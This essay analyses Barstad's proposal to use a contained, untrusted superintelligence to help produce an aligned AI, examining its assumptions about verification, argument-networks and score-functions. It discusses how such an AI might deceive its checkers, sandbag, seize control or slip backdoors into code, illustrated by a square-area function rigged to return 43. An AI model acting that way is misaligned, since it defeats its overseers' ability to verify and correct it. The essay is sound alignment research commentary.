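# The assumptions behind Tor Økland Barstad's case for AI-assisted alignment

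## What Barstad proposes and which assumptions the posts state

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it want, and to keep doing so once it is far more capable than they are. AI-assisted alignment uses AI systems to help make other, usually more capable, AI systems safe and aligned. Proposals usually start with a helper too weak to do serious harm. Tor Økland Barstad argues that people might instead start with a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that they do not trust, and use it to get one they can trust.

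Barstad has followed superintelligence as a hobby since 2009 and alignment since 2014. The argument appears in *AGI-assisted Alignment*, a series on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, appeared in June 2022. The second, published on 9 July 2022, is about the kind of program people should request from the AI. A later post, *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions*, is about judging long arguments by breaking them into small pieces. Barstad also planned a post on computer-checkable proofs but postponed it. In November 2026, the series page still described the series as ongoing.

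Most of the series is a conversation between Barstad and a hard-to-please "imaginary friend", so many of the sharpest objections to the plan are Barstad's own.

### The plan, step by step

Barstad begins by comparing requests to a superintelligence by how easily it could fake a good answer. If people asked for the source code of an aligned AGI, in a form as easy as possible to verify, the result would look helpful, but they would have no easy way to tell whether it was a trap. A fake proof of a mathematical conjecture would be much harder to pass off as real. Other requests fall between these two, and Barstad wants to keep to those whose answers are hard to fake and see how much they can achieve.

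What makes that end attractive is a gap between verification, which is checking whether a proposed answer is right, and generation, which is producing one. Where checking is much the easier of the two, people can use answers that they could not have found themselves, even from a source they distrust. The plan then goes roughly like this:

1. The operators contain the AI, preferably too early rather than too late. Containment, or boxing, means running an AI with no route to the outside world except channels its operators choose. They also keep those channels narrow. An AI that looks for bugs, say, might highlight suspect lines of code and have no way to write an explanation.

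2. They ask only for things that are hard to fake, and for the most part they ask for programs. Barstad's name for the right sort of program is an STV, a "Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program": a narrow, readable, testable program that people request in place of a direct answer. The toy example is chess, where the operators would ask for a program that searches for good moves instead of asking for a move. Such a program has to work in general, which makes it harder for the AI to slip in one bad answer at the moment when that answer matters.

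3. They check the program. Besides reading it, they run it on its test range, meaning the inputs on which people can and will safely check a program's output. They also have other AI systems, and humans where possible, write programs for the same job. Then they look for output convergence, which is agreement between answers from different systems or routes, and which Barstad takes as evidence that the answers are right.

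4. They use the programs that pass to check things they could not check before. The case that matters most is a program that predicts how human reviewers would answer questions. With it, the operators could assess an argument far too long for anyone to read, provided the AI lays it out as an argument-network: an argument split into linked small steps, each of which a reviewer can judge separately. A score-function is a program that rates such a network, partly from predictions of whether human reviewers would accept each step.

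5. They go round again with harder requests. Barstad hopes for "a positive feedback-loop of sorts", in which people accumulate abilities they have verified and the original AI becomes safer to deal with.

6. The cycle ends when people have an AGI system that they have good reason to think is aligned. They may request candidates for that role quite early on. In one version the operators at first read neither the code of the candidate nor the argument in its favour. They run it on separate, closed-off hardware as one member of a "council" of AGI systems, and see whether the members agree. Barstad regards this as an intermediate step, and would have people inspect the code later, once they have made the whole arrangement safer.

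A high score in step 4 is useful only if the AI cannot also earn one for false conclusions. Barstad would therefore have AIs argue both for and against a claim. Wiggle room is the extent to which contradictory conclusions can both earn high scores under the same rules, and a good score-function would leave very little of it.

One LessWrong commenter told Barstad that a superintelligence would already have to be aligned to want to help. In his answer, Barstad relies on training pressure and does not assume goodwill. Developers keep adjusting a system whose answers are visibly poor, so training selects for systems that at least look aligned. An AI that cares only about its reward might prefer to seize control of the world, but if containment holds, its next best option is to produce output that its operators will reward. If they have asked for something that is harder to fake than to do, the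 AI does it. Barstad grants that a system might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, though it would have reason not to do so blatantly.

That answers the objection that the plan needs a friendly AI to begin with. It also makes the plan depend entirely on what the operators can detect, because training corrects only the faults that somebody notices and rewards a fake that looks as good as the real thing.

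### Why start with an AI that is already dangerous

Barstad gives two reasons for the work. First, superintelligence may arrive before anyone has solved alignment, and a team in that position would do better with a plan than by improvising. Second, a team that believes its system is aligned could use these methods to check, and might catch a mistake.

When the imaginary friend suggests that this is a way to avoid solving alignment, Barstad replies that the best outcome would be a first superintelligence that is robustly aligned from the start. Barstad compares the work to geoengineering, which people can research while they also cut emissions. An unfinished draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, also compares it to unit tests, small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. Unit tests do not guarantee that a critical system works, but skipping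 them would be unwise.

The premises have to meet different standards in the two uses. If the method is a second check on a system that is in fact aligned, it can fail without disaster, so long as nobody relaxes other precautions because of it. A contingency plan has to work even against a system that may be looking for weaknesses in it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barstad quotes at length, expects useful help much sooner. He thinks AI systems will be generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing fixes, in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay *AGI Ruin* Barstad quotes at the start of the series, is far more pessimistic about getting such help before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

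Barstad finds both views of how abruptly AI will advance plausible, but leans towards Yudkowsky's. In the "mainline" scenario behind the argument-networks, an AGI quickly becomes superintelligent, earlier systems have given little help with alignment, and one or a few teams have sole access to the technology for some days or months. Barstad does not offer this as a forecast. Barstad would prefer to have help from safer systems, and the series is about what to do if it does not come.

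Barstad agrees with Christiano that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field of research and development. If Christiano is right about timing, people can do much of their checking on the work of systems that cannot yet overpower them. But Barstad applies the same confidence to work that may come from a superintelligence that wants to fool the checker, and ordinary experience of research and development is a much weaker guide to that case.

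Barstad acknowledges that much of this has precedents. In the book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested asking an oracle, an AI that answers questions, for things that are hard to find but easy to verify. Steve Omohundro's "Safe-AI Scaffolding" also has each system help build a more powerful successor. But Omohundro wants every system in the sequence to be provably safe, including the first, whereas Barstad starts with a system whose safety nobody can guarantee.

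### The two lists of assumptions

Barstad twice sets out assumptions as a list. In the argument-network post, the conversation opens with a request to "temporarily assume" five things:

- AGI systems can argue for claims in such a way that the entire argument splits into pieces.
- A reviewer can judge each piece on its own, even if it takes some explaining.
- No piece is too overwhelming for a smart human.
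- People can get AGI systems to try as hard as they can to build argument-networks that earn a high score.
- People have software that predicts how various humans will respond to questions, arguments and code. It need not always have a prediction, but it is usually accurate and avoids overconfidence.

Barstad singles out the last of these as "non-trivial". The imaginary friend says that none of the assumptions seems safe, but agrees to accept them for the sake of argument.

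The other list is in the unfinished draft. Its title refers to two existing proposals: Debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a human judge, and factored cognition, in which people split a hard thinking task into small parts. A notice at the top calls the draft outdated and half-finished and says that Barstad has moved on to a different one. Some of its later headings have nothing under them but notes in Norwegian. So the list is better evidence of what Barstad at one time thought the method needed than of a settled position. It has four prerequisites:

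- AGI at a roughly human level. Barstad did not think the technique would work with the systems of the time, or at least not very well.
- Successful containment, by people who erred on the side of containing the AI too early.
- Systems that predict human answers. Their scope and precision can be modest, but they need some minimum accuracy.
- Systems that maximise their score on every individual request, for certain types of task. With unlimited skill at training AI these would be trivial to get, Barstad writes, but how hard they would be to get in the real world, on a deadline, is unknown.

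Both lists include prediction of human answers and earnest pursuit of a high score. Only the second includes containment, though the opening post also assumes it when Barstad asks the friend to suppose that the AI is boxed in and cannot hack its way out directly. The whole technique depends on the assumptions about splitting arguments, which the draft leaves out of its prerequisites.

The order of the prerequisites is also a problem, because the operators need a predictor of human answers before they can score argument-networks, and they may have to get it from the AI they distrust. To test it thoroughly, they would have to show people material that the AI wrote, which is one of the things Barstad most wants to avoid. The draft's term for such risky contact is "touching the lava", and Barstad calls getting and verifying the predictor with little or no such contact "a bit of a conundrum".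 The operators therefore have to obtain one of the plan's most important tools using only the weaker checks that come before it.

Two other premises are on neither list. One is that verification is easier than generation, which Barstad treats as a principle that several people have pointed out and that alignment work can use heavily. The other is the value of comparing separately built systems, a technique Barstad brings up repeatedly. The plan depends on both as much as on anything Barstad lists. If checking were no easier than generating, there would be nothing to request in step 2. If separate systems tended to fail in the same way, their agreement in steps 3 and 6 would mean little.

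### How confident Barstad is

In the opening post, Barstad claims to have an outline, though not a watertight argument, of how to reach an aligned system while reducing risk, "not to 0%, but to way less than 50%", if people carry out the suggestions faithfully. Barstad gives no calculation for the figure. It covers the whole path, so the risk at each step would have to be much lower. As an illustration, if the plan took ten rounds and each had an independent 5% chance of going fatally wrong, the total risk would be about 40%. To bring the total below 10%, each round would need a risk of about 1%. The imaginary friend raises a similar objection, that having many techniques which each help a bit does not show that the process as a whole is safe. Barstad concedes that there are good points in this.

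In the draft, Barstad gives the techniques "good odds of solving the alignment problem in theory", but says they could fail in practice because there may be too little time or computing power, and because containing an AGI is a social and organisational challenge as well as a technical one. Barstad reports "cautious optimism" about argument-networks in particular, and agrees with the friend that nobody should rely on them working out.

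Barstad says that he designed the argument-network methods for hypothetical future systems with superhuman abilities, not for any current AI. Results from today's models therefore bear on the premises only indirectly. If people can catch a present-day model's errors and tricks, that does not show that they could catch a superintelligence's. Failures today are more worrying but not decisive, because the plan uses the AI's own superhuman abilities. Barstad expects a superintelligence to write much more thorough tests than a human would, and thinks that a score-function that works as it should would give the AI an incentive to search for explanations whose every step a smart human can understand.

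## Whether checking is easier than generating

Barstad relies heavily on the premise that checking is easier than generating, but hardly argues for it. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he supports it by quoting Bostrom and Christiano in a note about which of the ideas are new. Bostrom gives the example that finding a mathematical proof may take insight beyond any human, but a simple mechanical procedure can check it. Christiano makes a broader claim in reply to Yudkowsky, whom he reads as saying that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano calls that view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because it fits badly with experience in research and development. Barstad adds that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates the power of verifiability, but admits that he does not understand why Yudkowsky sees it differently and that this irks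 him.

Bostrom and Christiano are not claiming the same thing, and neither claim is quite the one that Barstad's plan needs.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most modest claim, that some tasks are easy to check, is certainly true. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 221 takes some trial and error, while checking 13 × 17 takes one multiplication. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For many of these problems, computer scientists know no quick way to find the certificate.

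The definition only covers "yes" answers, however. The factor itself is a short certificate that a number has a factor below 100, but there is no obvious certificate that a plan has no dangerous message hidden in it, because the checker has to rule out every possible message. For many practical questions, nobody can write down the test. In an example from LessWrong, an AI gives someone buying a fridge a mathematical proof that a certain fridge best serves the buyer's long-term values. The buyer could not check the proof, because few people understand their own values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about those values.

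Christiano claims that checking is usually easier than doing in research as people actually practise it. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. Sceptics reply that in many fields most of the expertise lies in knowing what to ask. Someone who cannot program can see whether an app runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. Experts miss things too. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map. One sceptic suggested that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a mistake meant a death sentence, but the reply was that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either.

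Barstad's plan needs checking to stay easier than generating even when the author is more intelligent than the checker and wants to deceive. Kempe made an honest mistake, but a deceiver would look for mistakes that the particular checker is likely to miss.

Barstad needs checking to be easier than generating only for requests that people have chosen because the answers are hard to fake, not for research in general. He can give up on the rest. That makes the premise much easier to defend, but it may leave people with very little worth asking for. In a later LessWrong comment, Barstad lists some tasks inside the test range: producing prime numbers, choosing chess moves, predicting experimental results from past data, and predicting how people will answer questions that other people wrote. His examples of tasks outside it are predicting people's answers to questions that involve AI-written material,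 and judging whether a set of instructions would produce machines that copy a strawberry molecule by molecule. He concedes that most of the requests that would help are outside the test range. People therefore need some reason to trust a program on inputs that nobody has checked.

### Why a program might be harder to fake than an answer

STVs are supposed to supply that reason. An AI that hands over a program has to fix the program's behavior before it sees the questions, so any special treatment of particular questions has to be in the code. Barstad gives the example of a calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418. An honest design wouldn't need that circuitry, so finding it would be a reason for suspicion.

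The operators can also ask for formal proofs, in which every step follows a stated rule, so a computer can check them. Ideally the AI would prove that the entire program does what it should. Failing that, it might prove something about one part, or prove that a rewritten version always gives the same output as the original. If the two versions gave different outputs for even one input, that would refute the proof of equivalence and cast doubt on the proof system and whoever made it. Barstad would also treat a missing proof as evidence, because the narrower the program, the stranger it would be if a superintelligence could not prove that it works.

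The operators can also test programs against data they have held back. They can compare a program's predictions of human behaviour with records of real people that the AI never saw. They can test a proof-finding program on theorems that mathematicians have already proved, to see whether it finds proofs reliably.

Held-back data can test a program only on inputs for which the operators have data. A proof can cover every input, but only if somebody can state exactly what it should prove. Barstad therefore also looks for ways to make it harder for a program to behave well where people look and badly where they do not. One suggestion is to search for changes to the code that do not worsen the outputs people can check or make the program longer, but greatly change outputs people cannot check. If such changes exist, good test results are weak evidence about the rest of the program's behaviour,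 and Barstad would often trust both the program and its author less.

Another suggestion is to reward short code, and for this Barstad gives a worked example.

### The square with an area of 43

An author has to write a function that takes the side of a square and returns its area. The judges test it only on sides between 3.2 and 4.77, and award points for accuracy and for using few characters. The author has a competent rival who is trying to win. The author also wants people to believe that a square with side 10 has an area of 43, when its area is 100.

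The tests do nothing to stop this, since nobody will test a side of 10. But the trick takes extra code. In the programming language Python, with *s* for the side, the honest program and two dishonest ones might look like this:

| Program | Characters | Largest error on tested sides | Output for a side of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `s*s` | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| `43 if s==10 else s*s` | 20 | 0 | 43 |
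| `s*s-57*(s/10)**99` | 17 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 43 |

The last program contains no "if" that a reader might notice. It subtracts an amount that is far too small to affect the output for any tested side but equals exactly 57 when the side is 10. It passes every test, but it is longer than the correct program. In Barstad's terms, the program's author cannot simultaneously pass the tests, cheat on an untested input and keep the code as short as a determined rival's.

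This depends on the rival, because if it also wants people to believe in the 43, nobody submits the honest program and the penalty disappears. The case for comparing separate AI systems depends partly on whether they would compete in this way.

Rewarding short code also depends on the truth being simple. Suppose a courier charges a fixed rate per kilogram but doubles it above 20 kg, and the judges only test parcels of up to 10 kg. The shortest program that passes leaves out the doubling, so it is wrong about heavy parcels even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. An honest author who included the doubling would lose points for the extra code. Barstad concedes that rewarding short code does not always work and can even force a program to overfit, meaning that it fits the tested cases but fails on others.

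His remedy is to vary the range of inputs that the operators tell the AIs are open to testing. The operators sometimes overstate that range, without awarding or deducting any points, and sometimes make it smaller than it needs to be. If the predictions change when the range shrinks, overfitting is a problem. This would catch some cases but not the courier's, because a program that leaves out the doubling looks the same whether the judges test up to 10 kg or up to 5 kg. The check would wrongly indicate that there is no overfitting.

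The program that predicts human reviewers matters most to the plan, and it is probably more like the courier's prices than the area of a square. People's judgements are full of exceptions, and a short rule that fits their answers to safe questions may be wrong about their answers to strange ones. If the predictor contains a neural network, the length of the source code is also a poor guide to what the network has learned. Barstad would allow such components only if their influence on the rest of the program was limited.

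The imaginary friend asks whether the AIs could guess which experiments people are unlikely to carry out, and not bother to be accurate about those. Barstad thinks they might, and does not rule out that they could guess with high confidence. He hopes that methods such as rewarding short code would help even then. He calls it "an open question" how far anyone can guarantee that a program that passes every check has no unfriendly behaviour hidden in it.

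### The program that may never stop

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a counterexample to the general claim that checking is easier than generating. Anyone who can program can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

The first answer in the comments was that people can reject what they are given. Someone who asks for a program that halts might get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if arithmetic is inconsistent. They can say "try again". Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that exceeds six inches by a millionth of an inch can ask for a taller one. Another commenter thought Wentworth had misunderstood what verifying means, because the checker can demand a proof along with the program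 and reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Barstad would do much the same, since he wants the AI to make its work as easy as possible to check.

Sending work back helps when the checker is unsure, but not when the checker is confident and wrong, which is what the rest of the argument was mostly about. Wentworth's defenders pointed out that a hostile author looks for cases that will fool the checker as well as the test, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. The other side replied that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but that AI systems could do the searching, and a flaw is quite easy to confirm once found. One commenter had looked at some of the results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and reported that laypeople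 could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

The sceptics objected that people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle to confirm, so not having seen one is weak evidence that none exist. The optimists suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. With software, people can also settle the matter by attacking the system and seeing whether the attack works.

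The optimists have the stronger case on confirming flaws. But another reader asked how repeatedly having the AI point out a problem and people fix it would give those people good reason to believe that no problems are left. Barstad's operators face this difficulty. At some point they have to run the program, and their evidence then is a record of searches that found nothing more. How reassuring that record is depends on whether the searchers were as capable as the program's author and wanted to find problems.

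### Knowing what to ask for

In a comment on Barstad's first post, John Maxwell raised an objection that applies even if the checking is perfect. Maxwell had some similar ideas about alignment and was interested in machine-checkable proofs, but was unsure how useful they would be. He quoted a remark that finding the right specification, the exact statement of what a program should do, is one of the biggest challenges in formal methods. He added that this seems harder to hand over to an unfriendly AI than proving. Programmers in the LessWrong discussions similarly complained that writing a full specification is often as much work as writing the program.

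Maxwell also doubted that any single check could be completely reliable. A human inspector may miss code that appears to do one thing but does another. If a program inspects the output instead, the AI may exploit a flaw in that program. He thought such measures reduce the risk without removing it, but could still be worthwhile if people combined many of them in the right way.

Barstad told Maxwell that he had left out some of these matters for length and planned to cover them later in the series, but he postponed the post on proofs that he had in mind. In the second post, he gives part of an answer by proposing programs that translate between code and plain descriptions of what the code does. People could use these to search for two pieces of code that fit the same description but behave very differently, which would show that the description omits something important. They could also translate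 back and forth several times to see whether the meaning changes.

That is a good way to find out that a request is ambiguous, but people would still have to decide which version they meant. They would also get no warning if the description was precise but described the wrong thing. This is hardly a worry for an area function, but it may be most of the problem for "an aligned AGI", because there is no agreed definition to compare with the AI's.

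### Two machine-checked proofs

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which were posed in 2000. The agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI had the result checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. According to Quanta Magazine, this gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

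This is the asymmetry that Bostrom described. The problem had resisted mathematicians for decades, yet a computer could check the solution mechanically. The check would also work on a proof from a hostile author if the checking software had no flaw the author could exploit. So Barstad's premise looks strong for problems that people can state formally, even against a deceiver.

However, the computer verifies only the theorem as somebody wrote it down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the material OpenAI published narrowed the original claim. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, described the result as a blowup under a smooth outside force. A blowup without an outside force is a different theorem, and someone reading headlines could easily confuse the two.

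In October, OpenAI had a proof, machine-checked in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. It took the proof to a committee of five outside experts. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explained on 3 November that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and making sure that the Lean version matched the 1,147-page informal proof. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version first and the informal proof later.

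On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. If someone claims to have found a prime number above a million, but their formal theorem only requires an odd number above a million, the proof can be flawless and still fail to establish the claim. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

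So the experts did something useful without finding the proof or even following all of it, which is encouraging for Barstad. But the weak point was in the specification, where Maxwell expected trouble. There is no sign that anyone put it there on purpose, though an author who wanted to deceive would target the same place. The committee was also unusually well equipped to notice the weakness. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had written a description of the problem with Edward Witten, so the experts had a clear idea of what the theorem should contain. Anyone checking a proof that an AGI is aligned would have much less to guide them.

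Experts' time was also scarce. Along with their findings, Douglas and colleagues released the rest of their material from OpenAI, with every item marked as unassessed. They could not promise to review every submission from other people. Barstad's plan involves many rounds of requests to a system that may work far faster than OpenAI's did, and for each new kind of request, someone would have to confirm that the formal version means what people think it means.

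## Whether human judgement can be extended by splitting arguments into steps

Nobody could read a million-step argument that an AI is safe. Barstad hopes nobody will have to, as long as people could judge any single step and software can predict their judgements. He is more open about the weakness of this premise than of any other, saying that the method may not be feasible and having his imaginary friend explain what could go wrong.

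The friend compares the method to answering a child who keeps asking why. The child is told that it has to go to bed because it is night, and that it is night because the Earth spins. The child often doesn't notice how much each answer leaves out, and a full answer would branch in many directions. Even a small step may use concepts that take a long time to learn. People also have little short-term memory and cannot picture shapes in higher dimensions.

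Barstad agrees with all of this. He replies that there are usually many ways to show that something is true, and the AI needs only one in which a smart human can follow every step. To convince people of Pythagoras' theorem, for example, it could write a theorem-proving program and argue that the program is reliable, instead of explaining a proof.

### How a network gets its score

In *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions*, each node of a network contains either an assumption or a step from some assumptions to a conclusion, which other nodes can then use. The AI has to mark these links and explain any term that might be unclear. Under the strictest rules, it could only fill in templates. In "X is an A, all As are Bs, so X is a B", for example, it would choose only the names. Ideally, a reviewer would not know what the whole argument is meant to prove.

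Software then predicts whether particular reviewers would agree with each node, how confident they would be, and whether they would say it follows the rules. Barstad thinks a real reviewer might need 30 to 60 minutes or more for one small step, but people would review only a small fraction of the nodes, or none.

The score-function combines these predictions and could give more weight to people who are hard to fool. If fewer than 0.1% of them would reject a typical node but 1% would reject a particular one, the difference may be a sign of a trick. The score-function could also penalise long chains of reasoning and favour conclusions that the AI reaches by several routes.

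Finally, AIs look for wiggle room by building the best networks they can for both "x" and "not x". In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad starts with mathematicians as the reviewers and allows that an AI might be able to convince them of almost anything. The operators would then tighten the rules, perhaps by accepting only steps that reviewers would be very confident about, or by predicting what reviewers would say when they had high blood sugar and had been reminded of common mistakes. If an AI then needed many more steps to reach a contradiction, the rules would be working.

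As far as Barstad knows, Debate has no equivalent of this search for contradictions. He thinks Debate may work better for AGI around human level, but that argument-networks, if people can get them to work, could give stronger assurance against tricks.

Tighter rules reduce what Barstad calls reach, the range of questions on which an AI can build a high-scoring network for at least one answer. He can imagine low wiggle room being achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere, and "this AI is aligned" is not a statement of pure mathematics. His solution is to use vague steps sparingly, as a builder might use wood in parts of a skyscraper but not for its frame. But even a few can make an argument much less reliable. If an argument needs five vague steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the argument has at most a 59% chance of being sound.

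### How errors add up

Even reliable steps can lead to a wrong conclusion if there are enough of them. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 steps, and each is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, people would have to get only about one step in 19,500 wrong.

Extra routes to the conclusion raise the probability that at least one is entirely right. With three independent routes of 1,000 steps each, that probability is 1 − (1 − 0.37)³, or about 75%. If the three routes share half their steps, it drops to about 57%, because a mistake in the shared half invalidates all three.

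Barstad suggests estimating how likely each node is to be wrong, and which nodes would tend to be wrong together, for instance because they make the same move in slightly different words. A computer would then run many random trials, each time removing the nodes that had "crumbled" and checking whether the rest were enough to reach the conclusion. This is a sensible way to do the calculation, but somebody has to supply the estimates. The most dangerous connection between two nodes is a human blind spot that affects both. If nobody knows about it, the simulation will treat the nodes as independent and overestimate the chance that the argument holds.

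For formal reasoning, it would be better for reviewers to approve the rules of inference and let a computer apply them, instead of approving each step. If a proof of 1,000 steps uses only ten rules, and each rule has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 99%. Barstad mentions Leibniz's hope that people in a dispute would one day be able to say "let us calculate", and describes himself as agnostic about how far such proofs can extend beyond mathematics.

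EleutherAI, a research group, ran into the problem of accumulated error when it tried factored cognition on an early language model. Every step had to be right for the answer to be valid, and the model made more mistakes as the problems got deeper. Today's models are far more reliable at each step, but that only allows longer chains before a mistake becomes likely.

A deceptive AI can also exploit long chains. It can put one false step among 1,000 and make it look no more suspicious than the others. An honest opponent may then know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers who work on Debate call this an obfuscated argument.

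In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this problem called prover-estimator debate. The opponent puts a probability on each step instead of having to find the flaw, and the AI that made the argument then has to dispute one of those probabilities. They proved that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one, but only for stable arguments, which are roughly those where small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the verdict. A chain of 1,000 steps can be unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the probability of the whole from 37% to 90%.

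Barstad's method doesn't require anyone to find the false step in an obfuscated argument. If an AI can build such an argument for "not x" that scores as well as the honest argument for "x", the contradiction shows that the score is unreliable, though people still wouldn't know which answer was right.

### The bowl that leaks on Sundays

That works only if false arguments lead to contradictions. In March 2023, Barstad discussed this with Wentworth in the comments on a LessWrong post about handing alignment research over to an AI. Wentworth thought the proposal was "hosed" if the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge the steps, especially as they might not realise it. He saw no built-in way to check whether they were judging correctly or being asked the right questions. Barstad replied that if reviewers lack the expertise, a capable AI should have wiggle room, meaning it could lead them to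 opposite conclusions. The operators would reward the AI for showing that it can do this.

Wentworth replied that a score-function could avoid rewarding contradictions and still reward falsehoods. Barstad agreed. He regards freedom from contradiction as necessary but not sufficient. Someone could write a score-function that gives high scores to conclusions they like, and it would never contradict itself.

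Barstad therefore wants to restrict score-functions until the only practical way to avoid contradictions is to pick out good human judgements. The code has to be short, so that it cannot contain a long list of favoured conclusions or enough intelligence to choose them. It can use only a limited number of questions about the nodes, perhaps 40, and these should be general. No part of the program should be able to identify the network's subject.

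Barstad compares this to making a bowl. A bowl that holds water is often easier to make than one that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, because the second needs everything the first needs plus a way to leak on Sundays. Similarly, a score-function that is right about almost everything but wrong about a few chosen things should need extra code and so lose to a simpler one, as in the example of the square's area. Its errors would also have to go unnoticed while other AIs tried to earn high scores for predictions that people can safely refute, such as what a certain program will output.

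*Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform* describes a way to test whether the restrictions work. It considers all argument-networks that would score highly under at least one score-function that does well under the operators' rules. If an AI can sneak in a bias towards "x" without losing points, an AI should also be able to sneak in a bias towards "not x", so the set would contain networks for both. AIs could be set to look for such networks, and if they find networks for both conclusions, the rules are too loose.

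This is a good answer to the worry that an AI will smuggle in arbitrary falsehoods. It is a much weaker answer to mistakes that all the reviewers share, because errors in their own judgement can lead to false conclusions without any special mechanism. If the plan had been carried out in 1850, practically any physicist would have accepted the false step that if two events happen at the same time for one observer, they happen at the same time for every observer. A network that used this step would have scored well, and a network against it would not, because reviewers would have rejected its premises. The false step would have passed with little wiggle room, and short score-functions of every kind would have agreed on it.

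Experiments eventually exposed that mistake, and Barstad's operators could run experiments too, but they could not safely give a superintelligence real power to see whether their reviewers were right about it. Barstad accepts that human errors are often regular and predictable, but points out that people also get things right in regular and predictable ways. His rules, however, can tell errors from correct judgements only where the errors lead to a contradiction or a failed test.

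The limit on length also has a gap. The score-function can call the software that predicts reviewers, and that software's code doesn't count towards the limit. This exemption is hard to avoid, since nobody expects a short program to predict human judgement. But if all the functions in S call the same predictor, an AI could hide a bias there without making any of them longer. The functions would then agree because they shared the bias, and the search for contradictions in A might find nothing.

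### What Ought's experiments found

Wentworth added that his main objections were in an earlier essay, which argues that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. He gave companies and bureaucracies as evidence, along with an experiment from the research organisation Ought's *Factored Cognition* project.

In this experiment, one person worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it on to the next person, who did the same. A participant told Wentworth that people spent most of their turns catching up and often repeated each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* was more cautious, writing that the groups did find the puzzles hard. But it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software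 were at fault, so there was not "much to conclude" about the larger question.

The result hardly changed Barstad's mind. He found it about as informative as his own memories of group projects at school. He is somewhat skeptical of dividing up work himself, and as the only developer of an app with many users, he has never tried to outsource its core code. But he thinks his plan differs from the relay in important ways. The players had to split whatever puzzle they got, while a superintelligence could search an enormous number of possible arguments for a rare one that splits well. The players also had to construct a solution in pieces, whereas Barstad's reviewers would only have to evaluate a solution. The reviewers would have a full sitting for each piece, and the process could be thousands of times less efficient than ordinary work, because software would do nearly all the reviewing.

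The difference between constructing and evaluating seems to me the most important of these, and it makes the relay poor evidence against Barstad. But some of the relay's problems may also affect evaluation. One commenter on Wentworth's essay, who had worked in engineering teams, said that the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, which is hard to see unless one person knows about both. A fault in an argument can likewise be invisible to someone who reviews only one node. One reviewer might accept that a system is safe because it has done no harm in tests. Another might accept that it is fine to connect a safe system to the internet, taking "safe" to mean that it cannot do harm. Each judgement is reasonable, but the argument fails because "safe" changes meaning between the two steps.

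Barstad would require the AI to define such terms and use them consistently. He also concedes in his draft that looking at one node at a time can hide a concept's weakness, and he suggests having hostile AIs search for questions that would reveal it, drawing on several nodes if necessary.

Another experiment, by Ought (2020), is closer to what Barstad has in mind because it tested whether people can evaluate an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then supported it with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

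Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method's best settings passed 11 claims, 10 of them true. But these settings also rejected 14 true claims, so the method was right about only 69% of the claims. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and with another reasonable choice accuracy fell to 59%. Ought called the method "brittle". It could not show that arguments with two levels of support worked better than arguments with one, and Barstad's networks would have many levels.

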